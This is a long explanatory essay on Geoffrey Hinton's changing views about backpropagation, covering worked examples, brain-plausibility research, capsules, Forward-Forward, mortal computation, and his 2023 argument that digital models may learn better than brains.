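# Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind about backpropagation and his 2023 alarm about AI

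## Backpropagation and what Hinton doubted about it

Geoffrey Hinton (born 1947) is a British-Canadian computer scientist and emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks. He left Google in May 2023, partly because of his age. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he also left because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence relates to human intelligence.

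Hinton's change of mind had a lot to do with backpropagation, the procedure used to train nearly all modern AI systems. He did as much as anyone to make it standard, but he doubted for years that brains learn this way and spent a good part of his career looking for a method they might use instead. By November 2023, when Rothman (2023) profiled him in the New Yorker article *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, he worried that artificial brains had become better than biological ones.

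### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, after the cells they loosely imitate. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the activity of one affects the other. Hinton explained to Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews, that each neuron multiplies the activities in the layer below by the weights, adds up the products and outputs some function of the sum. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) gives the example of a network that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Ten thousand input neurons hold the brightness of the pixels in a 100-by-100 image, a few layers of several thousand neurons follow, and two output neurons stand for "hot dog" and "not hot dog". Random weights produce worthless answers, and the network learns by changing the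 weights until its answers are good.

A neural network could eventually learn by trial and error. This would mean changing one weight slightly, running a set of examples, keeping the change if the answers improve, and moving on to the next weight. Hinton calls this a "dumb mutation algorithm". It is slow because every weight needs its own test. Backpropagation gets the same information by calculating the gradient, which is how much the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Because it calculates this for all the weights together, Hinton estimates that it is faster by a factor of roughly the number of weights, or a billion times faster for a network with a billion weights.

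The smallest network that shows the method has one input, one hidden neuron and one output. The input is x = 1. The hidden neuron computes h = w₁·x and the output is y = w₂·h, with starting weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2. The target is t = 2, and the loss, which measures the error, is ½(y − t)².

1. Run the network forwards. This gives h = 0.5 and y = 1. The output is 1 too low and the loss is 0.5.
2. Ask how the loss depends on the output. The derivative is y − t = −1, which means that raising y a little lowers the loss by about the same amount.
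3. Get the gradient for w₂. Changing w₂ moves y in proportion to h, so the gradient is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
4. Pass the error back to the hidden neuron. Changing h moves y in proportion to w₂, so the loss depends on h with slope −1 × 2 = −2.
5. Get the gradient for w₁. Changing w₁ moves h in proportion to x, so the gradient is −2 × 1 = −2.
6. Move each weight against its gradient, here by 0.1 times its size. Then w₁ becomes 0.7 and w₂ becomes 2.05.

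The new output is 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, and the loss has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.16. A second round brings the output to about 1.70.

Trial and error finds the same slopes. Raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4802, a slope of −1.98, and a smaller change would bring the slope closer to −2. But this method needs another run of the network for each weight, whereas backpropagation would reuse the −2 from step 4 for every weight feeding into the hidden neuron and for every layer below it. Real networks also apply a nonlinear function in each neuron, which adds one more factor to each product. Otherwise the procedure is the chain rule of calculus, applied from the output backwards.

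Hinton did not invent backpropagation, and he has complained about getting the credit for it. He told Ford that many people had come up with versions independently, and that the one he worked on was David Rumelhart's idea, from 1981, when Hinton was a postdoc in San Diego. Histories usually count Seppo Linnainmaa, whose Helsinki master's thesis dates from 1970, among the earlier inventors. Hinton and Ronald Williams helped Rumelhart formulate the method and got it working, but they published nothing at the time. Hinton then moved to Carnegie Mellon to work on Boltzmann machines, another kind of learning network, which he found far more interesting. He came back to backpropagation in 1984 only to have something to compare them with, and found that it worked much better.

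Hinton does claim credit for the demonstration that made people care about backpropagation. In the 1986 *Nature* paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, a network learned facts about a family tree. Given "Charlotte" and "mother", for example, it had to produce "Victoria". Without being told what features people have, it learned a set of them for each name, spread over many neurons, and used them to work out relationships. This excited one of the referees, a psychologist. The wider field took much longer to accept backpropagation, since other methods beat it on small datasets in the early 1990s. Most computer vision researchers remained unconvinced until 2012, when two of Hinton's students won an image recognition competition with almost half the error rate of the best rival systems.

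### Why it looks wrong for a brain

Synapses are the junctions between nerve cells, and their strengths change as an animal learns. If the hidden neuron were a nerve cell and the two weights were synapses, several steps of the calculation would become awkward.

The formula for correcting w₁ includes w₂. In a brain, a synapse on the hidden cell would therefore have to change in proportion to the strength of a later synapse on a different cell. Nerve fibres carry signals forwards, so a separate return path would need to hold a copy of w₂ and update it as w₂ changes from 2 to 2.05 and beyond.

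The network also has to keep its activities until the error comes back, because the gradient for w₂ uses h and the gradient for w₁ uses x. By then, new input has reached the senses. The error also needs a separate backward pass, which carries a different kind of quantity through the network while forward processing pauses, but animals do not obviously stop seeing in order to learn.

The 1986 paper conceded that the procedure, in its existing form, was not a plausible model of learning in brains, and recommended looking for more plausible ways to follow a gradient. *Local processors*, a 2026 review of computation in dendrites (the branches on which nerve cells receive input), still calls backpropagation biologically implausible, citing its need for symmetric feedback pathways and for carrying errors across layers.

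Some of these objections are weaker than others. The copy of w₂, for example, need not be exact. If a fixed 1 replaced it in step 4, the gradient for w₁ would be −1 instead of −2, which is too small in magnitude but has the right sign. Feedback alignment, one of the approximate methods that *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) compares with exact backpropagation, works in a similar way. It sends errors back over fixed random connections, and the forward weights tend to adapt to them. The objections therefore count heavily against the brain using textbook backpropagation, but less against it using a rough approximation.

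### The 2017 interview and the 2018 correction

On Wednesday 13 September 2017, Hinton spoke to Steve LeVine of the news site Axios at an AI conference in Toronto. LeVine's article opened by reporting that Hinton wanted to dispense with his own breakthrough. According to that opening, as reproduced two days later in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017), Hinton was now "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and said, "My view is throw it all away and start again." LeVine paraphrased him as saying that substantial progress would probably require entirely new methods. Other scientists at the conference disagreed.

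LeVine applies the words "deeply suspicious" to backpropagation. In the only full sentence of Hinton's that contains them, he said that what comes next will depend on a graduate student who is "deeply suspicious of everything I have said". That remark is about how science renews itself, and it follows a line from Max Planck about science advancing one funeral at a time. Hinton may have used the phrase twice, or he may have used it once, about all his work, and LeVine applied it to the part readers had heard of.

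Hinton also objected to backpropagation's reliance on labelled data, meaning examples that people have marked with the right answer, like millions of photographs labelled "hot dog" or "not hot dog". A child needs very few such labels. Analytics India Magazine's *Back propagation* quotes him as saying of the method, "I don't think it's how the brain works", and "We clearly don't need all the labeled data." *What Neural Nets Really Are* (Briggs, 2017) gives a longer extract from the article, in which Hinton says of unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, "I suspect that means getting rid of back-propagation."

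This was a weak argument against backpropagation. The procedure needs a target, the t in the example, but the target can come from anywhere. The next word in a piece of text, hidden from the network, can serve as the target without any human labelling. Yoshua Bengio was training networks that way in the 1990s, as Hinton told Ford, and the family-tree network had already got its targets from the third term of each fact. Large language models also use backpropagation to learn to predict the next word. Hinton's objection in 2017 was to the way people mostly used the method then, for classification with labels.

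The remark caused a stir because so much depended on the method. Two weeks later, MIT Technology Review quoted a Princeton psychologist as saying that literally everything in deep learning was based on it. Joseph Beck, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, speculated that Hinton might have raised the topic because he was working on an alternative. WPI's *Challenging the Field* (2017) reports that Hinton twice declined by email to say. He was working on capsules, an attempt to organise networks more like the columns of the cortex.

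The following year, Ford asked Hinton about the interview. Hinton said his remarks had been reported without their context: he had been talking about understanding the brain, and had raised the possibility that backpropagation was the wrong way to do it. If the brain used something else, that would be "an interesting candidate for artificial systems". He had not meant that anyone should drop backpropagation. It was the mainstay of all the deep learning that worked, and to stop using it "would be crazy".

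The correction seems right on the main point, and the quotation about how the brain works supports it. But it doesn't fully cover the remark on unsupervised learning, which LeVine introduces as an answer to a question about machines: how neural networks could become intelligent on their own. Hinton also told MIT Technology Review that month that the field should be asking what was "really deficient" in its current methods, and the magazine describes him as convinced that AI would get past its limits by building a bridge to biology. It seems that in 2017 he did suspect AI would need something new, though less firmly than the headline implied, and that a year later he remembered the part of the conversation about brains.

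### Three claims

The episode runs together three claims that come apart quite easily:

- The brain does not use backpropagation.
- Whatever the brain uses is a better method.
- AI has to replace backpropagation in order to advance.

The brain might avoid backpropagation only because cells cannot carry it out, and use a worse method instead. Or the brain's method might be better, while backpropagation is still good enough to take AI a very long way. By 2018 Hinton was leaning towards the view that the brain does not use backpropagation, though he said "We don't know for sure". He called the brain's method interesting but did not go as far as calling it better, and he rejected the demand to abandon backpropagation outright.

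The claim that AI must replace backpropagation has not held up so far. Al Mubasher and Awad, surveying the field in August 2026, found that network designs had become far more varied but training methods had not, and that the largest systems shown to work still depended on backpropagation or close relatives of it. They caution that part of its lead over rival methods comes from hardware, because today's chips handle the large, dense blocks of arithmetic it requires well and sparse, local updates badly.

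In 2023, Hinton reversed his view that the brain has a better learning method than backpropagation. He has never settled on whether the brain uses backpropagation, and his confidence has kept changing.

### Hinton's answers about the brain

For a long time Hinton argued that the brain could do backpropagation. In 2007 he gave a workshop talk titled "How to do backpropagation in a brain". In later years, when people said neurons couldn't do it, his stock reply was that a stem cell can turn into an eyeball or a tooth, so surely evolution could turn one into something that does backpropagation. This argues only that it is possible, and gives no evidence that evolution actually did it.

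In April 2020, after the doubts of 2017, Timothy Lillicrap, Adam Santoro, Luke Marris, Colin Akerman and Hinton published a more constructive paper, the review "Backpropagation and the Brain" in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*. They accepted that feedback connections in the cortex could hardly deliver the error signals of strict backpropagation, and proposed that feedback might instead nudge the activity of neurons. In the small network above, feedback would push h slightly above 0.5, and the difference between the two values would determine which way the synapse changes, so no cell would have to transmit the error itself. Neuroscientists still work from this review; *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) is one of the recent papers that cite it.

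Less than two years later he sounded more negative. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, appeared on 2 February 2022 but must date from late 2021, since Hinton describes a paper of his from February 2021 as "earlier this year". He still did not rule out backpropagation in the brain, but on whether it was the brain's algorithm he said, "I'm beginning to think it's probably not." Later in the conversation he said that he no longer believed it was.

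Hinton's main reason for doubting that the brain uses backpropagation was arithmetical. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, of which he allotted perhaps 10 trillion to vision. A person fixes their gaze on something about 10 billion times in a life, which leaves a thousand adjustable synapses for every glance, and probably more. Artificial networks pack a lot of knowledge into few weights. A few billion are enough to translate moderately well between 50 languages. One voxel, the smallest unit of volume in a brain scan, holds roughly that many synapses, but nobody expects it to store 50 languages. Hinton concluded that backpropagation is good at squeezing knowledge into few connections, while the brain is good at extracting knowledge from little experience, so the brain probably uses a different algorithm.

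The premises are reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Earlier in the same conversation, Hinton describes a counterexample, a network he successfully trained by backpropagation to read handwritten digits. It had 60,000 training examples and about half a billion weights, a number chosen to match the brain's ratio of synapses to glances. So backpropagation can work with many weights and little data. The arithmetic does show that evolution faced different constraints, since a synapse takes few resources to maintain while experience may get the animal killed, and this is some reason to expect a different method.

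He was more certain about backpropagation through time, the version for networks that process sequences such as video, in which errors travel back through every earlier moment as well as every layer. He said there was "no way in hell" that the brain did that, because a visual system that handles a continuous stream in real time cannot also go back over the past. Hanson suggested that the brain might manage it with delays or a slower parallel circuit, and said that Hinton's kind of argument came close to proof by lack of imagination. Hinton agreed that this was a danger and gave Noam Chomsky's argument that language is not learned as his favourite example.

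Hinton is more open in the most recent of these statements, from Sana's *Rethinking AI's power and limits*, an interview given after he left Google in May 2023. He says he has wondered for some thirty years whether the brain does backpropagation, and would work on that question if he were still doing research. He believes that the brain gets gradients somehow, because learning without them is so much worse. Whether it gets them from an approximate version of backpropagation or from a completely different technique is "a big open question". These views are consistent, since Boltzmann machines also yield gradients, by a method he finds much more beautiful. He says he would love the brain to work that way but thinks it doesn't.

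### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best new evidence comes from mice. Looking for a gradient in a brain requires knowing what the gradient should be, and normally nobody knows how a given neuron affects an animal's success. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this problem by choosing each neuron's effect themselves. In each of six mice, they picked eight or ten neurons and split them at random into two groups. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards the angle that earned sugar water, and activity in the other turned it away. In terms of the small network, they had set w₂ to be positive for some cells and negative for others, so they knew which way a correct teaching signal should push each cell.

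They then compared activity near each cell body with activity in the cell's far dendrites, which receive feedback from elsewhere in the brain. Chemicals like dopamine, which send the same signal to large numbers of cells, would have affected both groups alike. Instead, in all six mice, the helpful neurons' dendrites were relatively more active while the error was shrinking, and the unhelpful neurons' dendrites were relatively more active while it was growing. When the team used light to switch on inhibitory cells that damp these dendrites, the signals vanished and learning broke down. *Nature* published the study in February 2026. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, the study's senior researcher, Mark Harnett, calls it the first biological evidence of neuron-specific instruction in the cortex.

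This removes one old reason for scepticism, the belief that the brain could not send separate corrections to individual cells. It also suggests how the brain might avoid a separate backward pass, since input and feedback can arrive at different parts of a cell at the same time. It does not establish that the brain uses backpropagation. The signals tracked the rate at which the error was changing, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. The signals were also weak. A classifier using them before the outcome correctly classified trials as successes or failures 57% of the time. Francioni and colleagues could not say whether the signals serve to change synapses or only contribute to ongoing computation, or whether they travel from layer to layer or arise separately in each. Damping the dendrites may also have disrupted more than the teaching signals.

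Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, built a simulated cortex that approximates backpropagation with two populations of cells, one for representing things and one for errors. Activity and learning both run continuously, without alternating phases, and errors have their own connections. They think the idea should be taken seriously because cells that respond to a mismatch between expectation and stimulus have been found in humans, monkeys, mice and birds, and a brain with error cells ought to make full use of them. A simulation like this can rebut the claim that no cortex could approximate backpropagation, but showing that a real one does requires recordings.

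Target propagation, which is still a competing theory, sends back the activity a neuron should have had. In the small network, the hidden neuron would receive the value h = 1, since 2 × 1 equals the target output. The gradient and the target would both increase w₁, and they would also agree if w₂ were negative. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) presents a model that trains a multilayer network this way, with each dendrite computing its own error from top-down excitation and local inhibition. Francioni and colleagues note that their mouse data could also fit target propagation. Their task shows which way the signal pushes cells one step from the output, where both theories make the same prediction, so distinguishing them will require an experiment that follows the signal further back.

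## The alternatives Hinton worked on: capsules, Forward-Forward and mortal computation

When Hinton spoke to Axios in September 2017, he was about to publish a new kind of neural network built from capsules. Before he left Google in 2023, he worked on two more alternatives to standard deep learning: a training method called Forward-Forward, and an attempt to run neural networks on analog hardware, which he called mortal computation. Capsules changed the network's structure but kept backpropagation. Forward-Forward trained networks without backpropagation, and the analog hardware seemed to need a method that could do the same.

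### Capsules

Most image recognition at the time used convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detectors at every position in an image. These networks recognise a shape wherever it appears, but they have to learn separately what it looks like from each angle. Many also use pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small region and discards its exact position. HITB's *Google's AI Wizard Unveils a New Twist on Neural Networks* quotes Hinton as saying that "the way we're doing computer vision is just wrong", though he granted that it worked better than anything else.

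Hinton modelled capsules on the columns of the cortex, which he believed help people recognise objects from new viewpoints. A capsule is a group of artificial neurons whose joint output describes one object or part, including its position and pose. An ordinary neuron outputs one number, but in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) had each capsule output a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector's length gives the probability that the object is present, and its direction describes properties such as size, slant or stroke thickness. When they varied the 16 numbers for a handwritten digit one at a time and had the network redraw it, one of the numbers almost always controlled the digit's width.

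A probability cannot exceed 1, so the network has to shorten long vectors without turning them. It does this with a "squashing" function. If s is the total input to a capsule and ‖s‖ is its length, the output is

v = (‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²)) × (s / ‖s‖)

The first factor sets the new length and the second keeps the direction. An input of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes about (0.58, 0.77), which has length 0.96. An input of length 0.1 shrinks to a length of about 0.01.

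Capsules in a lower layer stand for parts and those in the layer above for wholes. The network has to work out which parts belong to which whole, and it does so by a procedure called routing by agreement:

1. Each part capsule multiplies its output by a learned matrix of weights for each possible whole. The result is a prediction of that whole's pose. A nose, for example, predicts where the face should be and how it is tilted.
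2. Each part capsule at first divides its output equally among the wholes.
3. Each whole capsule adds up the predictions it receives and squashes the sum.
4. The network measures how well each prediction agrees with the result, using the scalar product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way.
5. Predictions that agree get a larger share in the next round.

Suppose a part has two possible wholes and starts with a share of 50% for each. If its agreement is 0.8 with one and −0.2 with the other, the update changes the shares to about 73% and 27%. Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds of updates. If a nose and a mouth predict the same face, they reinforce each other, and the face capsule becomes active.

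The shares last only while the network processes one image, although adjusting them resembles learning. What the network has learned is stored in its weights. Sabour and colleagues trained these using a loss that penalises a digit's capsule for being short when the digit is present or long when it is absent. They minimised the loss with Adam, a standard method for turning gradients into weight changes. Because backpropagation supplied those gradients, capsules did not resolve Hinton's doubts about how the brain learns.

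On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the capsule network had an error rate of 0.25%, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with four times as many weights. It's not clear that routing caused the improvement. The capsule network was also trained to redraw the digit from the capsule's output, and without that task its error was 0.35% with three rounds of routing and 0.34% with one. Harder versions of the test provide better evidence for capsules. On pairs of digits that overlapped almost completely, the capsule network's error was 5.2% and the convolutional network's was 8.1%. On digits with slight distortions that were absent from the training data, the capsule network got 79% right and a comparable convolutional network got 66%. Hinton had predicted this kind of advantage.

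Capsules did less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the error was 10.6%, even after Sabour and colleagues combined seven networks. They noted that standard convolutional networks had done about as well when first tried on the same pictures. They explained that a capsule network is meant to account for everything in an image, and the backgrounds of photographs vary too much for a network of reasonable size. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference they had submitted the paper to, called the MNIST and CIFAR results promising but not close to those of the best methods.

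That September, Hinton told MIT Technology Review that the theory "just has to be right" and that its failure to work was "just a temporary annoyance". He had some reason to be patient, since he had waited nearly 30 years for backpropagation to succeed.

Other researchers took up capsules. *Learning with Capsules* (2022), a survey, describes many variants of routing, and *ARC-Net* (2020) used capsules to recognise people's activities from motion sensors. But capsules did not displace convolutional networks in mainstream image recognition. Sabour and colleagues had described routing as a kind of attention, in which each capsule selects which signals from the layer below to use. A different form of attention came to dominate much of AI through the transformer, a network design that other Google researchers published the same year and that also learns by backpropagation.

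### How Forward-Forward works

In late 2022 Hinton proposed Forward-Forward, which does change the learning rule. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on a different kind of data, and gives every layer its own goal.

Positive data are examples the network should accept, and negative data are examples it should reject. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Adamson, 2025) describes a simple way to make both for handwritten digits. The images have a black border, and ten of its pixels can serve as a label, one for each digit. A picture of a 7 with the "7" pixel lit is a positive example, while the same picture with the "4" pixel lit is a negative one. To tell them apart, the network must learn which label goes with which picture.

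Each layer makes this judgement for itself. It adds up the squares of its neurons' activities, a sum that Hinton calls its goodness, and compares the sum with a threshold θ. The probability it gives to the example being positive is

p = σ(goodness − θ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A layer of three neurons with activities 1, 2 and 0.5 has a goodness of 1 + 4 + 0.25 = 5.25. With a threshold of 3, the probability that the example is positive is σ(2.25), or about 0.90. If the example is positive, the error is only 0.10, and training adjusts the weights slightly to increase these activities. If it is negative, the error is 0.90, and the adjustment is about nine times as large in the opposite direction.

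The network then normalises the first layer's activities before passing them to the second. If the second layer received 1, 2 and 0.5 unchanged, it could repeat the first layer's classification by measuring their overall size, without learning anything new. The network therefore divides each activity by the length of the vector, √5.25 or about 2.29, and passes on 0.44, 0.87 and 0.22. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, as they do for every other example. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Jaiswal, Datta and Makin, 2025) describes this step as hiding the first layer's classification from later layers and leaving them only the pattern of features.

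To classify a new picture, the network can try all ten labels and pick the one with the highest total goodness. A small classifier trained on the layers' activities is quicker.

Forward-Forward still uses gradients. Each layer computes how its goodness depends on its own weights, which takes one short application of the chain rule. But no error passes from one layer to the layer below, so the method does not backpropagate through the network. It therefore avoids several of the biological objections to backpropagation, since no layer needs a copy of the weights above it or has to wait for a backward pass.

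The drawback is that an early layer gets no information about what would help a later one. Adamson trained networks of 2 to 32 layers and found that deeper layers improved later than shallow ones. A layer at a given depth took about the same time to improve however many layers were above it, as expected if no information passes down.

### How Forward-Forward compares with backpropagation

Early replications were encouraging. Gandhi, Gala and colleagues (2023), in *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm*, came within about 0.2 percentage points of backpropagation on MNIST, but took 63 passes through the data instead of 20. They also matched backpropagation at judging whether film reviews were favourable. Ororbia and Mali (2023), in *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, compared the two methods on five sets of small greyscale images and found they differed by at most a quarter of a percentage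 point.

These tests are too easy to show much. Ororbia and Mali also tried a network in which only the output layer learned and the hidden layers kept their random starting weights, and it still classified about 97% of MNIST images correctly. In the film review test, an older program had turned the words into useful numbers before they reached Forward-Forward.

Chen (2026) reports in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* that the original method scored about 59% on CIFAR-10, which has harder images. That is some 35 points below convolutional networks trained by backpropagation. Chen then built a much stronger version and compared it with a matching network trained by backpropagation.

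| Test | Forward-Forward accuracy | Backpropagation accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% | 98.8% | Gandhi and colleagues |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.3% | 89.3% | Ororbia and Mali |
| IMDb film reviews | 84.9% | 84.7% | Gandhi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 91.3% | 93.7% | Chen |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 67.3% | 73.2% | Chen |
| ImageNet-100 (larger photographs, 100 classes) | 49.4% | 75.6%, in a different network | Chen |

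The CIFAR rows are the fairest comparison, and in them Forward-Forward falls further behind as the number of classes grows. Chen found the reverse on artificial tasks, where Forward-Forward pulled ahead as classes were added, so good results on artificial data are a poor guide to performance on real images.

Chen seems too pessimistic in treating the ImageNet-100 result as a limit that tests on small images had hidden. A month earlier, *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) had reported 68.55% on ImageNet-100 for one version of its method, and about three points more after combining two improvements, so much of the 26-point gap came from Chen's particular system. A gap of several points remains, and the 75.6% is a modest target because that network learned its features without labels.

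The largest test is the full ImageNet collection, with a thousand classes. Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025), in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, were the first to train a Forward-Forward network on it successfully. The network's first guess was right 51.58% of the time, and the right answer was among its first five guesses 75.23% of the time. Hinton's students won the 2012 competition with a network that scored about 85% on the five-guess measure. For a current comparison, Al Mubasher and Awad list a transformer, trained with a form of backpropagation, whose first guess is right 85.65% of the time. The transformer is a newer design, so the learning rule does not explain the whole difference.

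The strongest of these systems have also moved some way from Hinton's proposal. Gong and colleagues measure goodness separately in different regions of the image and have each layer predict the class directly, which removes the need for negative data. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that a method of this kind no longer needs the second forward pass that gave Forward-Forward its name. Each layer still learns on its own. Chen suggests that several of the improvements work because they partly replace the guidance that backpropagation would send down from the output.

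Other brain-inspired methods show similar results. In Al Mubasher and Awad's survey, feedback alignment, which uses random return connections, falls far behind backpropagation on ImageNet. A variant whose return connections have the same signs as the forward weights comes within a few percent of backpropagation. So even a rough backward signal seems to help a lot, and having none seems to hurt performance. Nobody has fully explained why the gap grows with scale. *The Price of Locality* (2026) took up the question in September because earlier studies had repeatedly measured the gap without finding its mechanism.

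One practical argument for Forward-Forward is that it should need less memory, because a layer can learn immediately and then discard its activities. Chen tested this too, on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Backpropagation, with each batch of images split into smaller portions, used 4.18 gigabytes and processed 157 images a second. Forward-Forward used 7.90 gigabytes and processed 138. These results give little reason to prefer Forward-Forward on ordinary digital hardware at this scale, though Hinton had other hardware in mind.

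### Mortal computation

A digital chip stores each weight as a number, fetches it from memory and multiplies it by a neuron's activity. Analog hardware can instead represent the activity as a voltage and the weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through a component. The current through the component is then the product of the two. Currents that meet in a wire add up, so the total current is the weighted sum used as input to the next neuron.

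But analog components vary, so two devices with the same design will compute slightly different things. This is a problem for backpropagation, which requires exact knowledge of the forward pass's computation. Gandhi and colleagues write that the method cannot handle a "black box" in the middle of a network.

The small network from the explanation of backpropagation shows why. Its second weight, w₂, was 2. Suppose the component that holds it behaves like 2.3. The output is then 1.15 instead of 1, and the true slope of the loss for the hidden neuron is −0.85 × 2.3, or about −1.96. A program that uses the intended value of 2 computes −1.7, which is 13% too small. That error would be harmless by itself, but in a deep network each layer multiplies in its own errors, some too high and some too low, and the calculated gradient drifts away from the real one. Engineers could in principle measure every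 component, but they would have to measure billions of weights and repeat the work for each device.

The second difficulty is storage. Jaiswal and colleagues note that analog circuits can already run the forward pass efficiently, but backpropagation has to store the activities for later, which means converting them to digital form. That conversion takes up most of the chip area and power in such designs.

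Forward-Forward would avoid both problems, because a layer needs only its own inputs and activities and can treat everything below it as a black box. Each device would learn to use its own components, including their quirks. Its weights would then be useless in any other device, and its knowledge would be lost when the device failed, which is why Hinton called this mortal computation.

Hinton hoped to save energy. He told Rothman that "you would go from using a megawatt to thirty watts", a reduction by a factor of about 33,000, to roughly what a brain uses. The comparison is loose, because the 30 watts describe a brain rather than anything Hinton built, and a megawatt of digital hardware can serve a great many people at once. He also saw a benefit in variety, since there could be billions of cheap devices, all different, and each could keep learning throughout its life.

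The drawback is that nobody could copy what a device had learned. Every new one would have to learn from the beginning, or as Hinton put it, "They would have to go to school." An old device could teach a new one only by distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs, a method Hinton considers very inefficient. The weights of a digital model can be copied, an advantage that became central to his argument in 2023.

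Hinton spent his last couple of years at Google on this project. In the Sana interview he says "I never made it work", and that trying taught him to appreciate digital computation. He doesn't say what went wrong. The learning rule was probably part of the problem, since he wanted to run large language models this way and Forward-Forward was then far behind backpropagation even on CIFAR-10. His failure is only weak evidence that the goal is impossible, because brains learn on about that much power with components that vary. But it shows that he had no working alternative to backpropagation when he became alarmed.

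Others have continued parts of the idea. Ororbia and Mali argue that forward-only methods suit analog chips, but they concede that both Forward-Forward and their own version still need reworking to run on them. Jaiswal and colleagues designed a version for p-bits, devices made from unstable magnets that output a random 0 or 1 with a probability set by the input voltage. Because the chip processes only zeros and ones, it can replace most of its multiplications with look-ups. They estimate that this would cut energy use by a factor of 10 to 100, with accuracy close to that of the Forward-Forward variant they started from. That variant was 10 to 20 points less accurate than backpropagation on CIFAR-10.

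They tested the method only in software, and they project a far smaller energy saving than Hinton wanted. Their estimate also assumes an otherwise digital design that still stores the weights as numbers. Such a chip would save energy but would not be mortal, because its owner could still copy what it had learned.

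## The argument that digital models learn and share better than brains

Mortal computation would have meant giving up the ability to copy what a machine has learned. In the spring of 2023 Hinton decided that this ability might matter more than the energy he had hoped to save. At a panel that October at CBMM, MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, he said he had been thinking about analog computation when he "suddenly realized" that digital models trained by backpropagation might be better than brains. For 50 years he had thought that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but he no longer really believed it.

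His most compact statement of the argument is the abstract of "Two Paths to Intelligence", a lecture he gave in Cambridge on 25 May 2023, reproduced in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). It runs roughly like this:

- Analog hardware can learn on very little power, but its knowledge dies with it. A younger device can only learn to mimic the older one's outputs, and "education is a slow and painful process".
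- Digital hardware needs much more power, but it can run many copies of exactly the same model. The copies can look at different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes.
- Digital hardware can also use backpropagation, which scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.
- So large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge, and "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

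The abstract leaves out Hinton's argument, made three weeks earlier at MIT Technology Review's EmTech conference, that models hold more knowledge than people in far fewer connections, so their way of learning may be better. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, a longer version of the Cambridge abstract, gives sharing between copies as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The June 2025 abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (2025) gives sharing as only "one reason" and does not include backpropagation among the advantages of digital models.

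### More knowledge in fewer connections

At EmTech, Hinton said that large language models have about a trillion connections and the human brain has 100 trillion, according to the transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*. He guessed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, knew a thousand times as much as a person. Those figures would mean that GPT-4 stores 100,000 times as much per connection as a brain does. He thought this was because backpropagation "may be a much much better learning algorithm than what we've got". Asked what he meant by better, he said it can pack more information into only a few connections. He made the same comparison on the television programme *60 Minutes* and said it suggests that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections" (quoted in Digital Scholarship).

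The figure for the model is about right. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives 1.8 trillion weights as the best public estimate for GPT-4, and adds that a connection in the brain is probably considerably more complex than a weight. This complexity makes Hinton's puzzle harder, though people sometimes raise it as an objection to him. If a synapse can hold more than a weight, the brain has even more room and uses an even smaller share of it for facts.

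A better objection is that most of the brain does things other than store general knowledge. About four fifths of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to control movement, and Hinton himself had allotted some 10 trillion synapses to vision. If only one synapse in a hundred stores the kind of general knowledge people ask chatbots about, then a person also has a trillion connections for that knowledge, and the hundredfold difference disappears.

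The thousandfold difference in knowledge remains, but an obvious explanation is that the model has read more. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, set the limit at 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times the BabyLM limit. Even someone who read 300 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 50 years would read only 2.6 billion words, about a four-thousandth of Llama 3's training text.

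So a model holds perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person after training on thousands of times as much text. This is weak evidence about how efficiently the model or the brain stores what it learns. A nearly empty hard drive holds little data per gigabyte of capacity because little has been written to it. To show that the brain stores knowledge inefficiently, Hinton would need evidence from a brain that had taken in trillions of words and failed to retain them.

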